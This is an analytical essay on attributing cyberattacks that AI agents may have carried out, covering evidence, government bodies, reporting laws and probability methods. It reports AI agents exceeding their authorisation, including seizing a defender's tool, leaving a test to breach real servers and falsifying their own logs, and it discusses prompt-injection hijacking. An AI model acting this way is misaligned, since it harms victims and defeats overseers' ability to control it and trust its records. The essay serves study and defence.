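Without an account, investigators can fall back on TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures), the habits by which they recognise known groups. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested whether AI agents could imitate those habits. The researchers gave one model, Claude Opus 4.6, instructions based on public descriptions of five state-linked groups. Each imitator attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and one on a pair of public organisations. It faced two AI defenders separately on each network, for 20 runs in total. The defender had a 30-minute head start in every run.

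The attackers broke into the company network in all ten runs and took over 2 to 12 machines. In all ten runs on the other network, the defences held or the contest ended in stalemate, mainly because the network's sections were well separated. The researchers then compared the techniques used against the company with MITRE ATT&CK's files on the real groups.

| Group imitated | Country linked to the group | Techniques that appear in the group's file |
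|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| APT28 | Russia | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| APT41 | China | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| Sandworm | Russia | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 21 of 38 (55%) |

In all 20 runs, the agents began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten runs against the company, they also took over the defenders' security management tool and used it to send commands, though nothing in their instructions had suggested this.

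Balassone and colleagues conclude that the imitations could plausibly pass for the real groups and that AI fundamentally undermines attribution by TTPs. The match percentages support these conclusions less than they appear to. An 80% match with APT29's file would mislead an analyst only if the same actions matched other groups' files much less well, and many of these techniques are common. Logging in with stolen password hashes, for example, was supposed to distinguish the APT28 imitator, but it also appeared in runs imitating APT41, Sandworm and Lazarus. The study measured overlap between lists of techniques but did not test whether analysts could identify the attacker from the traces.

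The paper also claims both that an AI can pass for a particular state's hackers and that all AI attackers look much the same, which is hard to reconcile. If the second claim is true, an analyst who saw these traces would be more likely to conclude that an AI had attacked on behalf of an unknown operator than to blame North Korea. Balassone and colleagues say at one point that the imitations make attribution difficult because they are "too generic". Generic imitations would leave more cases unsolved, but they are less dangerous than a convincing false flag.

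The laboratory left out much of the evidence analysts normally use. None of the agents got in through deceptive emails, wrote its own malware, encrypted its communications with a control server or covered its tracks, all of which the real groups have done. The researchers acknowledge that they used one attacking model and, in the main experiments, one harness. An early repeat with another harness reproduced only two of the five profiles. The results support the narrower conclusion that a list of techniques is poor evidence of who attacked, especially if the intruder did not get far.

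An AI can copy a group's techniques without having its servers, funders or staff. Investigators traced the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through reused infrastructure, and American officials attributed Moonlight Maze partly through informants and intercepted messages. A state that uses an AI agent still has officers who know about the operation and someone who wants the stolen files.

These other kinds of evidence also have weaknesses when an AI is involved. The ransom note with the textbook Bitcoin address shows that a payment trail can start from something a model made up. If an agent acted without instructions, its choice of target may suit nobody's interests, and no informant will have heard of the operation. But informants might also hear nothing about a well-kept secret, so their silence is only slight evidence that nobody gave the order.

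### Did anyone want it?

Suppose the department knows that an AI agent logged in to the register with the staff account, opened the list of applications and created forty entries. Somebody may have told it to add them, a hidden instruction in an uploaded document may have hijacked it, or it may have approved everything unprompted as the quickest way to clear a backlog. The server would record the same actions in all three cases, so the log provides almost no evidence for one explanation over another (a likelihood ratio of about one).

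The differences are in what the model was given beforehand and what it produced as it worked. The company hosting the model may have records of both, and the operator may also have records of the tools the agent used.

| Explanation | Operator's instructions | Material the agent read | Agent's written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone told it to | Ask for the entries | Nothing that changes the task | Treats the entries as the task |
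| Someone hijacked it | Set an ordinary task | Contains an instruction to add the entries | Changes course after reading that instruction |
| It was misaligned | Set an ordinary task | Contains no such instruction | Chooses the entries as a means to some other end |

Real records may be less clear. An operator who writes "get this licence approved whatever it takes" neither requests a break-in nor rules one out. An operator could also have trained the model beforehand to add false entries, so the instructions it was given would look innocent. Or the agent may have falsified part of the record, as some agents did in the Hugging Face case.

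Software may help to find a hijacking. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a program that works backwards from a suspicious action through an agent's logs and compares each step with what the user had asked for. Its developers tested it alongside two general-purpose agents and five other tracing methods on 100 recorded attacks, which averaged four tool calls each. It was better at finding where the malicious instruction had entered, and it blamed fewer unrelated steps. All 100 cases were hijackings, so the test does not show how often the program would report a hijacking when the agent had misbehaved on its own. Investigators who find the planted instruction still have to work out who wrote it.

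Clark argues that an AI intruder's intentions are now "legible" because it explains itself in its code. The comments in the extortion attack show what the agent was trying to do at each step, but not who had set the goal. In one comment, the agent wrote that it had already copied the victim's data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. He also says he cannot determine where the Bitcoin address came from, because he has no access to the agent's instructions or configuration.

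Others thought an ordinary criminal was behind the attack. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought a person was still directing the model, and not a skilled one, since nobody had kept the key needed to decrypt the victim's records. The missing key could also be the agent's own mistake, or a sign that the operator cared more about destruction than payment. Still, the agent searched for cryptocurrency wallets and demanded a ransom, which is much more likely if a criminal was running it than if it had strayed from a legitimate task. The motive is more useful evidence here than the technical traces, but a case with no ransom note would be harder to judge.

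Rerunning the task may not settle the matter either. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that these agents choose their actions partly by chance, which makes an action hard to explain even afterwards. An agent that behaves well in ten reruns may still have misbehaved on its own the first time.

### Models that people run privately

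These methods can also work for open-weight models when operators use them through a hosting company, as many do, because the company can keep the same records as OpenAI or Anthropic. No hosting company has records when an operator downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware, and Chocron and colleagues leave such cases outside their method. They expect most capable agents to keep using hosted models, because these are convenient and include the strongest ones. Happe and colleagues, however, cite research suggesting that small models running locally can now compete at hacking. They also mention that in 2026 someone used an open-source harness to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously.

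If the model is private, the best evidence is on the operator's machine. If police can seize it, or a cloud provider can supply a copy of its disk, investigators may find the instructions, the harness settings and the agent's logs. They may also find evidence by luck, as they did with the exposed DeepSeek logs. Otherwise they have to work from payments, informants, the victim's records and the choice of target.

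An operator who claims that a private agent acted alone will usually be the only party able to prove it. Investigators should ask for the instructions and the full log, then check them against unpublished details from the victim's systems. An operator's statement that the log no longer exists counts somewhat against the claim, but people wipe machines for innocent reasons, and many small operators may never have kept a log.

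## 2016–2026: which government bodies decide who did it

Seized machines, hosting companies' logs and intercepted messages usually reach different parts of a government, which has to combine this evidence and decide whether to accuse anyone. In the United States, PPD-41, a directive President Obama signed in July 2016, divides up this work. It predates AI agents, and the government has since scaled back one of the three bodies the directive relies on.

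### An unexplained incident under PPD-41

Suppose the medicines register belongs to a US federal department. The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident by its effects, as an event on a computer network that endangers systems or the information in them. The forty false entries qualify whether a spy, a script or an AI agent created them. Four bodies then work in parallel:

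- The FBI leads the "threat response". It collects evidence, looks for other victims and provides attribution.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads the "asset response", helping the victim protect and repair its systems. Its agency CISA, created in 2018, now does this.
- ODNI, the intelligence director's office, leads on intelligence, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center.
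- The affected department keeps its services running, meets its legal duties and deals with Congress and the press.

Whichever agency learns of the incident first has to alert the others. The FBI would then copy the access log and seek records from the company hosting the AI model, while CISA checked other departments for similar entries. ODNI's centre would find out whether any intelligence agency had heard of a plan to tamper with the register. These jobs can conflict, since CISA may want to rebuild a server that the FBI wants to preserve.

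The FBI leads the investigation because serious incidents often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". That reason does not apply to an AI agent that acts without human direction, but the FBI is still a sensible choice because it can use warrants and subpoenas to obtain an operator's logs.

Forty false licences would probably not count as a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety. If the same thing happened in six departments, any two of the agencies involved could ask for a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The FBI, CISA and ODNI would normally belong to it. They could invite other agencies, companies or foreign governments, so an AI developer could take part only if invited.

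The group shares information and coordinates the work, but each agency keeps its own powers. A separate White House committee, the Cyber Response Group, handles policy. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) names the president's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, as its chair. The committee answers to the senior committees of the National Security Council, which answer to the president. If the FBI blamed an AI agent and the intelligence agencies blamed a state, these committees would have to deal with the disagreement.

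The response to SolarWinds followed this pattern. The FBI, CISA and ODNI formed a coordination group in December 2020 and, with the National Security Agency, issued the first statement tentatively blaming Russia. The White House formally accused Russia later.

### What Washington has closed and created

In August 2025 ODNI called its cyber centre redundant and decided to scale it back, expecting to save $10 million a year. It moved the centre's core functions to its Mission Integration office and to the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments. Current and former officials told Defense One (2025) that the centre was critical for sharing cyber information within the government and with other governments. The Cipher Brief warned of a return to the dysfunction that preceded the attacks of September 2001.

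ODNI may be right that the council's analysts can write the same assessments. Losing the centre would matter more in the first days of an incident, when somebody has to put the same question to 18 intelligence organisations and chase the answers. This work is especially important if the suspect is an AI agent acting alone, because part of the evidence for that explanation is that no agency can find a person who gave the order. ODNI did not say in its announcement which of the two offices would take the centre's place in a coordination group.

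The Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and company experts from 2022, is also gone. Its job was to explain how major intrusions had succeeded, not to name the culprit. Its best-known inquiry examined how Chinese state hackers read American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023. Egan and Nie recount that the board blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" and that Microsoft began adopting all 16 of the board's recommendations for the company.

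In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the memo, which cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The same order dismissed all members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). In May 2025 senators asked the department by letter to re-establish the cyber board (Office of Senator Warner, 2025), but it was still disbanded in February 2026 (Egan and Nie, 2026).

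In October 2026, President Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force" under the intelligence director, Jay Clayton. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its announced task is to coordinate federal work on AI, and Trump did not mention investigating incidents. The group reports to him and his chief of staff, so news of a rogue AI could reach the president through it as well as through PPD-41's committees. No published rule says which account takes precedence.

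### The centre that understands the models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, employs the government's main experts on advanced AI. They could help the FBI judge whether an agent's behaviour looked like a hijacking or a malfunction, but PPD-41 gives them no role, and CAISI cannot subpoena a developer's logs.

By November 2026 the centre also had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One director had lasted days and the next a few months. Two former officials said that staff were now reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White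 House.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the AI industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it more money. The critics' worry is serious for attribution because a White House that supports American AI companies might prefer a finding that China was responsible, and outsiders would have no published analysis to check it against.

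The centre's budget is about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, cites recommendations of $59 million to $100 million.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked CAISI and its parent, the standards institute NIST, to help bring AI into the government's incident response. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions and data poisoning. The second covers harm from an AI's misuse or malfunction, including a state using a hosted model to hack. They planned separate guidance for each.

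Investigators often cannot tell at the start whether an agent was hijacked, which belongs in the first category, or misaligned, which belongs in the second. Both sets of guidance would need the same first steps, such as saving everything the agent had read. More than 400 people discussed the problem at a workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report in November, still listed evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work.

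### Britain, Australia, the EU and China

Other governments also separate the people who investigate from the people who accuse.

| | Who investigates | Who names a culprit | Whom to tell, and how fast | Plan for an AI acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | National Cyber Security Centre; National Crime Agency for crimes | Ministers, usually citing the centre's assessment | General cyber rules: essential services tell their regulator within 72 hours | No dedicated public plan known |
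| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate; Federal Police for crimes | Ministers | General cyber rules: critical infrastructure tells the Signals Directorate within 12 or 72 hours, depending on severity | Arrangements under review since the Medicare breach |
| EU | National cyber agencies and police | Each member state, or the EU if all members agree | AI rules: the EU's AI Office or national authorities, mostly within 2 to 15 days | A code for developers covers loss of control; the EU's cyber crisis plan is general |
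| China | Police and national cyber emergency centres | Police, security agencies and the Foreign Ministry | General cyber rules: critical infrastructure reports serious incidents within 1 hour, most other operators within 4 | The national emergency plan mentions AI security; an official framework discusses loss of control |

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money than its American counterpart but no legal power to demand a developer's logs. It relies on companies' cooperation, so in a disputed case the police would have to obtain the evidence for it.

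China's deadlines, in force since November 2025, are the shortest. An hour is seldom enough to find out why an incident happened, but operators can report the basic facts first and the cause later. This is sensible for any reporting duty, because a victim who has to name a cause too early will guess.

Joint accusations are difficult for the EU because all 27 members must consent, and some may not have seen the evidence. None of the plans in the table sets out how officials would decide that an AI had acted without orders.

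### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

The definition counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report either case.

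The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies and 2 days if vital services are badly disrupted. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for these systems. Separate rules in the Act require makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code for them sets a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

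The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be in a closed test but ended up on a real company's servers, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption applies. The act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, including any run by a European spy agency.

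Two bills in Congress would create federal duties. One is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to a House committee. According to PYMNTS, the bill would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous incidents, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and give the department 48 hours to tell Congress about the worst ones.

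Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require certain incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These would include interference with a shutdown, hiding from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. A "loss-of-control scenario" would also count, even if it caused no damage.

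Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had entered Hugging Face, but the text dates from ten days earlier and may not cover that break-in. The bill exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but doesn't define other structured testing. It defines loss of control mainly as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. The Medicare agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, by means OpenAI had not authorised, so the company could also have disputed whether that case counted as loss of control.

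The bill would cover only companies that sell access to very expensive models and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not cover a spy agency's private model or one that a criminal had downloaded. Companies would not have to tell victims, and their reports to the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so a hacked company might never learn that the government knew whose agent had attacked it.

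Lieu's bill would also let the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, order a company to shut a model down. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the intelligence director and determine that a covered incident had occurred. Officials would therefore need at least a provisional attribution before using this power. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model and its activity records, which would help investigators whatever they suspected.

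### Proposals for an AI security review board

Egan and Nie want an AI Security Review Board to investigate serious incidents involving AI, starting with cyberattacks. Unlike the old cyber board, it would have full-time members, its own budget and subpoena power. It would publish its findings.

Australia's online census crashed within hours of opening in 2016, and officials and the public suspected a foreign state. After months of work, investigators found that the cause was an amateur attack on a badly prepared system. Such cases will become harder to resolve when AI agents are among the suspects, and the US government has no body responsible for investigating them afterwards.

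One objection to a new investigation board is that it would duplicate the work of existing bodies. The FBI already investigates, CAISI tests models and the National Security Agency has an AI Security Center. Egan and Nie reply that neither CAISI nor the NSA's centre can issue subpoenas or specialises in investigating incidents and publishing the results. Their reply is weaker for the FBI, which can already compel evidence, and a board questioning the same engineers might interfere with a prosecution. But the FBI closes a case when it has a culprit or runs out of leads, and it has no duty to explain to other developers what went wrong. Australia has given the job of explaining what went wrong to a separate Cyber Incident Review Board, which examines major incidents without assigning fault.

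Secrecy is a harder problem. Companies fear that anything they disclose will lead to lawsuits or fines. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but when Egan and Nie wrote, Congress had extended it only until September 2026. CNAS wants the law to cover misaligned AI explicitly. Confidential reports would encourage companies to be frank but would not help outsiders check an accusation. A board could publish the cause and the evidence for it while withholding details of software flaws that an attacker might reuse. If a government system were breached, however, the agencies might classify the evidence as well.

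Every proposal is weaker because it relies on developers. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident has no effect until then, and OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach. CNAS also cites a warning from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that companies are under less pressure to disclose incidents that stay inside their own systems. CNAS therefore proposes that developers report how they monitor their models as well as what they find. Investigators would then be able to judge how much weight to give a company's statement that it has found no involvement. The developers of Chinese open-weight models may be beyond the reach of an American subpoena.

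Even a well-run board would report months after an incident, too late to help an official decide whether to shut down an agent. Its findings would be more useful in later cases, because a published record of which incidents turned out to be attacks, errors or misaligned agents would give analysts a better initial estimate of how likely each cause is than news coverage does.

### Warning levels for loss of control

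Intelligence agencies watch for wars and coups by listing warning signs in advance and checking which have appeared. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this method to AI. It defines loss of control as a state in which an AI has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

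Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. They found documented examples of all seven, though some came only from experiments. The examples determine a warning level:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use |
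| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work and harm is large |

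The scale dates from February 2026, before the year's breaches, which are hard to place on it. The agents at Hugging Face took credentials, coordinated in ways OpenAI had not intended and falsified some of their records. That looks like three indicators and measurable harm in one case, which suggests level 4. But the agents came from a test, not from a product in use, and OpenAI could still switch them off. An official who stressed those facts might choose level 2. The scale also leaves unclear whether level 4 needs all of its conditions or only some.

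The levels describe the general danger and cannot identify the cause of a particular incident. A government could still use them to decide how seriously to consider that an AI caused an unexplained incident. Someone would have to set the level and publish the reasons, and no American agency has that job.

### The channel to Beijing

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If American investigators traced an intrusion to a Chinese company's servers, they could use the channel to send Beijing the server names, accounts and times. Chinese officials could then have the company search its records for matches, as OpenAI could have searched its own records earlier if Hugging Face had shared its clues. A reply with logs that matched details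 the Americans had withheld would be much better evidence of a test gone wrong than a denial alone.

A guilty state that received clues would learn what investigators had found and could destroy the rest of the evidence. Washington might therefore share only enough to identify the company, and keep back the other details to check the state's answer.

Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a hotline for cyber incidents to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election, and the message got through. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined.

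## 1999–2026: weighing the hostile-AI explanation against the others

Warrants, hotlines and developers' logs supply evidence, but analysts must still decide which explanation it supports. Intelligence agencies have long taught a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts score each piece of evidence against every explanation and favour the one with the least evidence against it. Experiments provide little evidence that ACH makes analysts more accurate, and it handles rare causes badly, including an AI agent acting without instructions.

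### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He thought analysts tended to pick an explanation early and then rely on evidence that agreed with it, a habit known as confirmation bias. Such evidence often fits rival explanations equally well, so collecting more of it doesn't show which one is right. Heuer calls ACH "surprisingly effective" and recommends it for controversial questions because it leaves a record of how analysts reached their judgment.

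Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, summarise his eight steps:

1. List every explanation worth considering, up to about seven.
2. List the evidence, including anything that ought to be there and is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and mark how well each piece fits each explanation.
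4. Remove evidence that fits every explanation, and reconsider the list.
5. Reach a provisional conclusion by looking for evidence against each explanation.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or misread.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the losing ones.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

In a common version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts score how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and then add up only the negative scores. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows that this can rank an explanation first when hardly anything supports it. Suppose four pieces of evidence fit explanation A very well and a fifth counts strongly against it, for a score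 of −2. The same evidence is almost all neutral about explanation B, and one piece counts mildly against it, for a score of −1. B ranks above A because its score is less negative.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper's idea holds for universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. But an intelligence question is usually about one event, and a single conflicting fact seldom refutes the claim that a particular government broke into a particular ministry.

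### What American analysts have to do

The American spy agencies' rules are less specific about method. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, stated levels of confidence without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how analysts work, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which has since been amended.

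The directive does not mention ACH. It tells analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations, and calls this particularly important when "low probability events could produce high-impact results". An AI acting on its own inside a government network is a good example. The directive also tells analysts to state any assumption on which a judgment depends, list signs that would change their minds, and consider whether a source might be deceiving them.

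Directive 203 assigns percentage ranges to the words analysts use for probability. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, "unlikely" 20 to 45%, "likely" 55 to 80% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. The directive also bars analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, which would rule out the older wording that said "with low confidence" that Iran had "probably" imported nuclear material.

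The directive exempts purely law-enforcement information, so a finding based only on the FBI's criminal evidence could reach cabinet officers without anyone being required to assess the alternatives in this way.

### Does ACH make analysts more accurate?

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned it. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. They knew which of 12 traits the man had, such as speaking a certain language, and how common each trait was in each tribe. If the traits are treated as independent, the correct probabilities for the four tribes are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

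The analysts who used ACH missed these figures by 26 percentage points on average, while those who chose their own method missed by 21. Random guesses would have missed by 33. With so few people, the gap between the two groups could be chance, but the result doesn't support ACH. Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without. ACH did help analysts recognise which traits were most informative, but those who were better at this were no more accurate.

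*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work. Nine of the 25 who used ACH chose the correct tribe (36%), as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Only three of the ACH group took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the other group. A tribe's size is the prior, and ACH has no step for priors. Only five of the trained analysts followed Heuer's central rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe.

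Other experiments have been similarly discouraging:

- Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in people with no professional experience of analysis. The study had 24 participants.
- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence of varying reliability about whether graffiti was the work of a gang or a street artist. ACH did not make their probabilities more consistent. Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith, in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence.
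- *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* tested only the layout of the matrix, on 161 people at a British university. With Heuer's layout, 62% chose the explanation that people would choose if they looked only at supporting evidence. When the researchers swapped the rows and columns, 39% did.
- Otzipka and Volbert ran the newest trial, with 159 psychologists and psychology students who acted as expert witnesses for the defence, the accusers or the court. ACH did not significantly change how credible they found a child's statement or which evidence they stressed. The comparison group was already following a German court rule that requires experts to test alternative explanations, so ACH had less room to help.

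RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) noted that agencies were increasingly using ACH and similar techniques without systematically checking whether they worked. In a pilot study of 63 finished intelligence products, those that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes, though some did not make their assumptions clear. A wider range helps when the true cause is unexpected, but the pilot did not measure whether the conclusions were right.

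None of these studies found that ACH improved accuracy. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), which covers six experiments, concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, and advises agencies not to require it.

These experiments did not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which is the part of the method that matters most for AI, because participants were given the list of explanations. The British analysts also knew that the captive had taken a truth serum, so they did not have to worry about deception. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that failed on an easy problem should work on a harder one, and the burden of proof now lies with those who recommend it. An agency can still list competing explanations without using ACH's scoring.

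Mandel and colleagues got better results with a simpler procedure. They adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across all 50 analysts. This reduced the average error by 61%, from 23 points to 9. Much of that reduction came from the arithmetic of averaging, since averaging random guesses reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' estimates also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random guesses could not do. Groups of only two or three analysts achieved most of the reduction in error, so a department with an unexplained incident could ask three analysts for separate estimates before they talk to one another.

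### One case in invented numbers

Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning as an alternative to analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The defender in Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model updates its suspicions by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true, then divides by the sum of these products.

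Suppose an intruder gets into a ministry's archive of old river levels, and the investigators have three clues. The intruder acted at machine speed, trying several routes within seconds and changing its approach after each refusal. The archive has no obvious value to a thief or a spy. An AI developer, asked to search its records, finds the same actions at the same times in the logs of one of its tests, and finds no instruction from a person to break in.

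All the numbers below are invented. The last three columns show how probable each clue would be if the explanation were true.

| Explanation | Prior | Machine speed | Worthless target | Match in developer's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Criminals | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary fault | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| AI acting unprompted | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

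For the first clue, the AI explanation gets 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The products for all four explanations add up to about 0.264, so the AI explanation's new probability is 0.009 ÷ 0.264, or about 0.034. The investigators then use the new probabilities as the priors for the next clue.

| Evidence so far | State | Criminals | Fault | AI | Directive 203's term for the AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
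| None | 25% | 60% | 14% | 1% | Almost no chance |
| Speed | 28% | 68% | Under 0.1% | 3% | Almost no chance |
| Speed and target | 31% | 30% | 0.6% | 38% | Unlikely |
| All three | 0.9% | 0.9% | Under 0.1% | 98% | Almost certain |

An intrusion that quickly changes its approach when a system refuses it is almost certainly not an ordinary fault, because a broken script does not adapt. But states and criminals use AI tools too, so this speed is only three times as probable if an AI acted unprompted as it is if one of them was responsible. Because the chance of an unprompted AI was very small to begin with, the speed raises it to only 3% here. An official who hears that 90% of unprompted AI intrusions look like this may mistake that figure for the chance that an AI acted unprompted.

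ACH would go wrong at the same point. Machine speed is evidence against a malfunction but not against a state, criminals or an AI, so those three explanations would tie for first with no evidence against them. The matrix would not show that one of them was 60 times as common as another to begin with.

The result depends mostly on the match in the logs, so it matters how hard that match would be to fake. If a state could arrange such a match with probability 0.3 instead of 0.01, the AI explanation has a probability of 78% and the state explanation 22%. Investigators have to ask how hard any clue that seems conclusive would be to fake. Those who studied the malware from the 2018 Winter Olympics learned this when they found that it contained a copied header.

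The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent under any given explanation. If an analyst counted the same burst of activity as two clues because it appeared in both the archive's access log and its database log, the probability of the AI explanation would rise from 3% to about 10% with no new information. ACH does not prevent this double counting. In an earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to notice.

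The 98% applies to any AI acting without instructions, and most such AIs would be misaligned or faulty rather than hostile. Suppose one in a hundred unprompted AI incidents comes from a hostile system, and that such a system chooses worthless targets as rarely as a foreign state does. The probability of a hostile AI is then 0.01% before the evidence is considered and about 0.1% after. To conclude that an AI was hostile, investigators would need different evidence, such as the destruction of backups or a series of targets that made sense only as an attempt to do harm.

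### Where a prior could come from

The 1% prior was invented, and a real agency would struggle to replace it. Before 2026 there were no confirmed breaches by AI agents acting without instructions. A prior of zero would stay at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times anything is zero. The standard correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each kind to the record. With no AI cases among 500 investigated incidents, it gives a prior of 1 in 502, or about 0.2%.

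The breaches of 2026 provide some real cases, but only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. The missing cases, such as intrusions by privately run agents, make AI incidents seem rarer than they are. News coverage makes them seem more common, because journalists report on rogue AIs but not on ordinary malfunctions such as failed database migrations.

A list of AI incidents also leaves out incidents with other causes, so it can't tell an investigator what she needs to know, which is the share of unexplained incidents that turn out to be the work of an AI. The Medicare breach would not have counted towards that share in June 2026, because no Australian agency had noticed anything that needed explaining. An agency could estimate the share better by recording the outcome of every puzzling incident, including those with mundane explanations, and allowing "unresolved" as an outcome.

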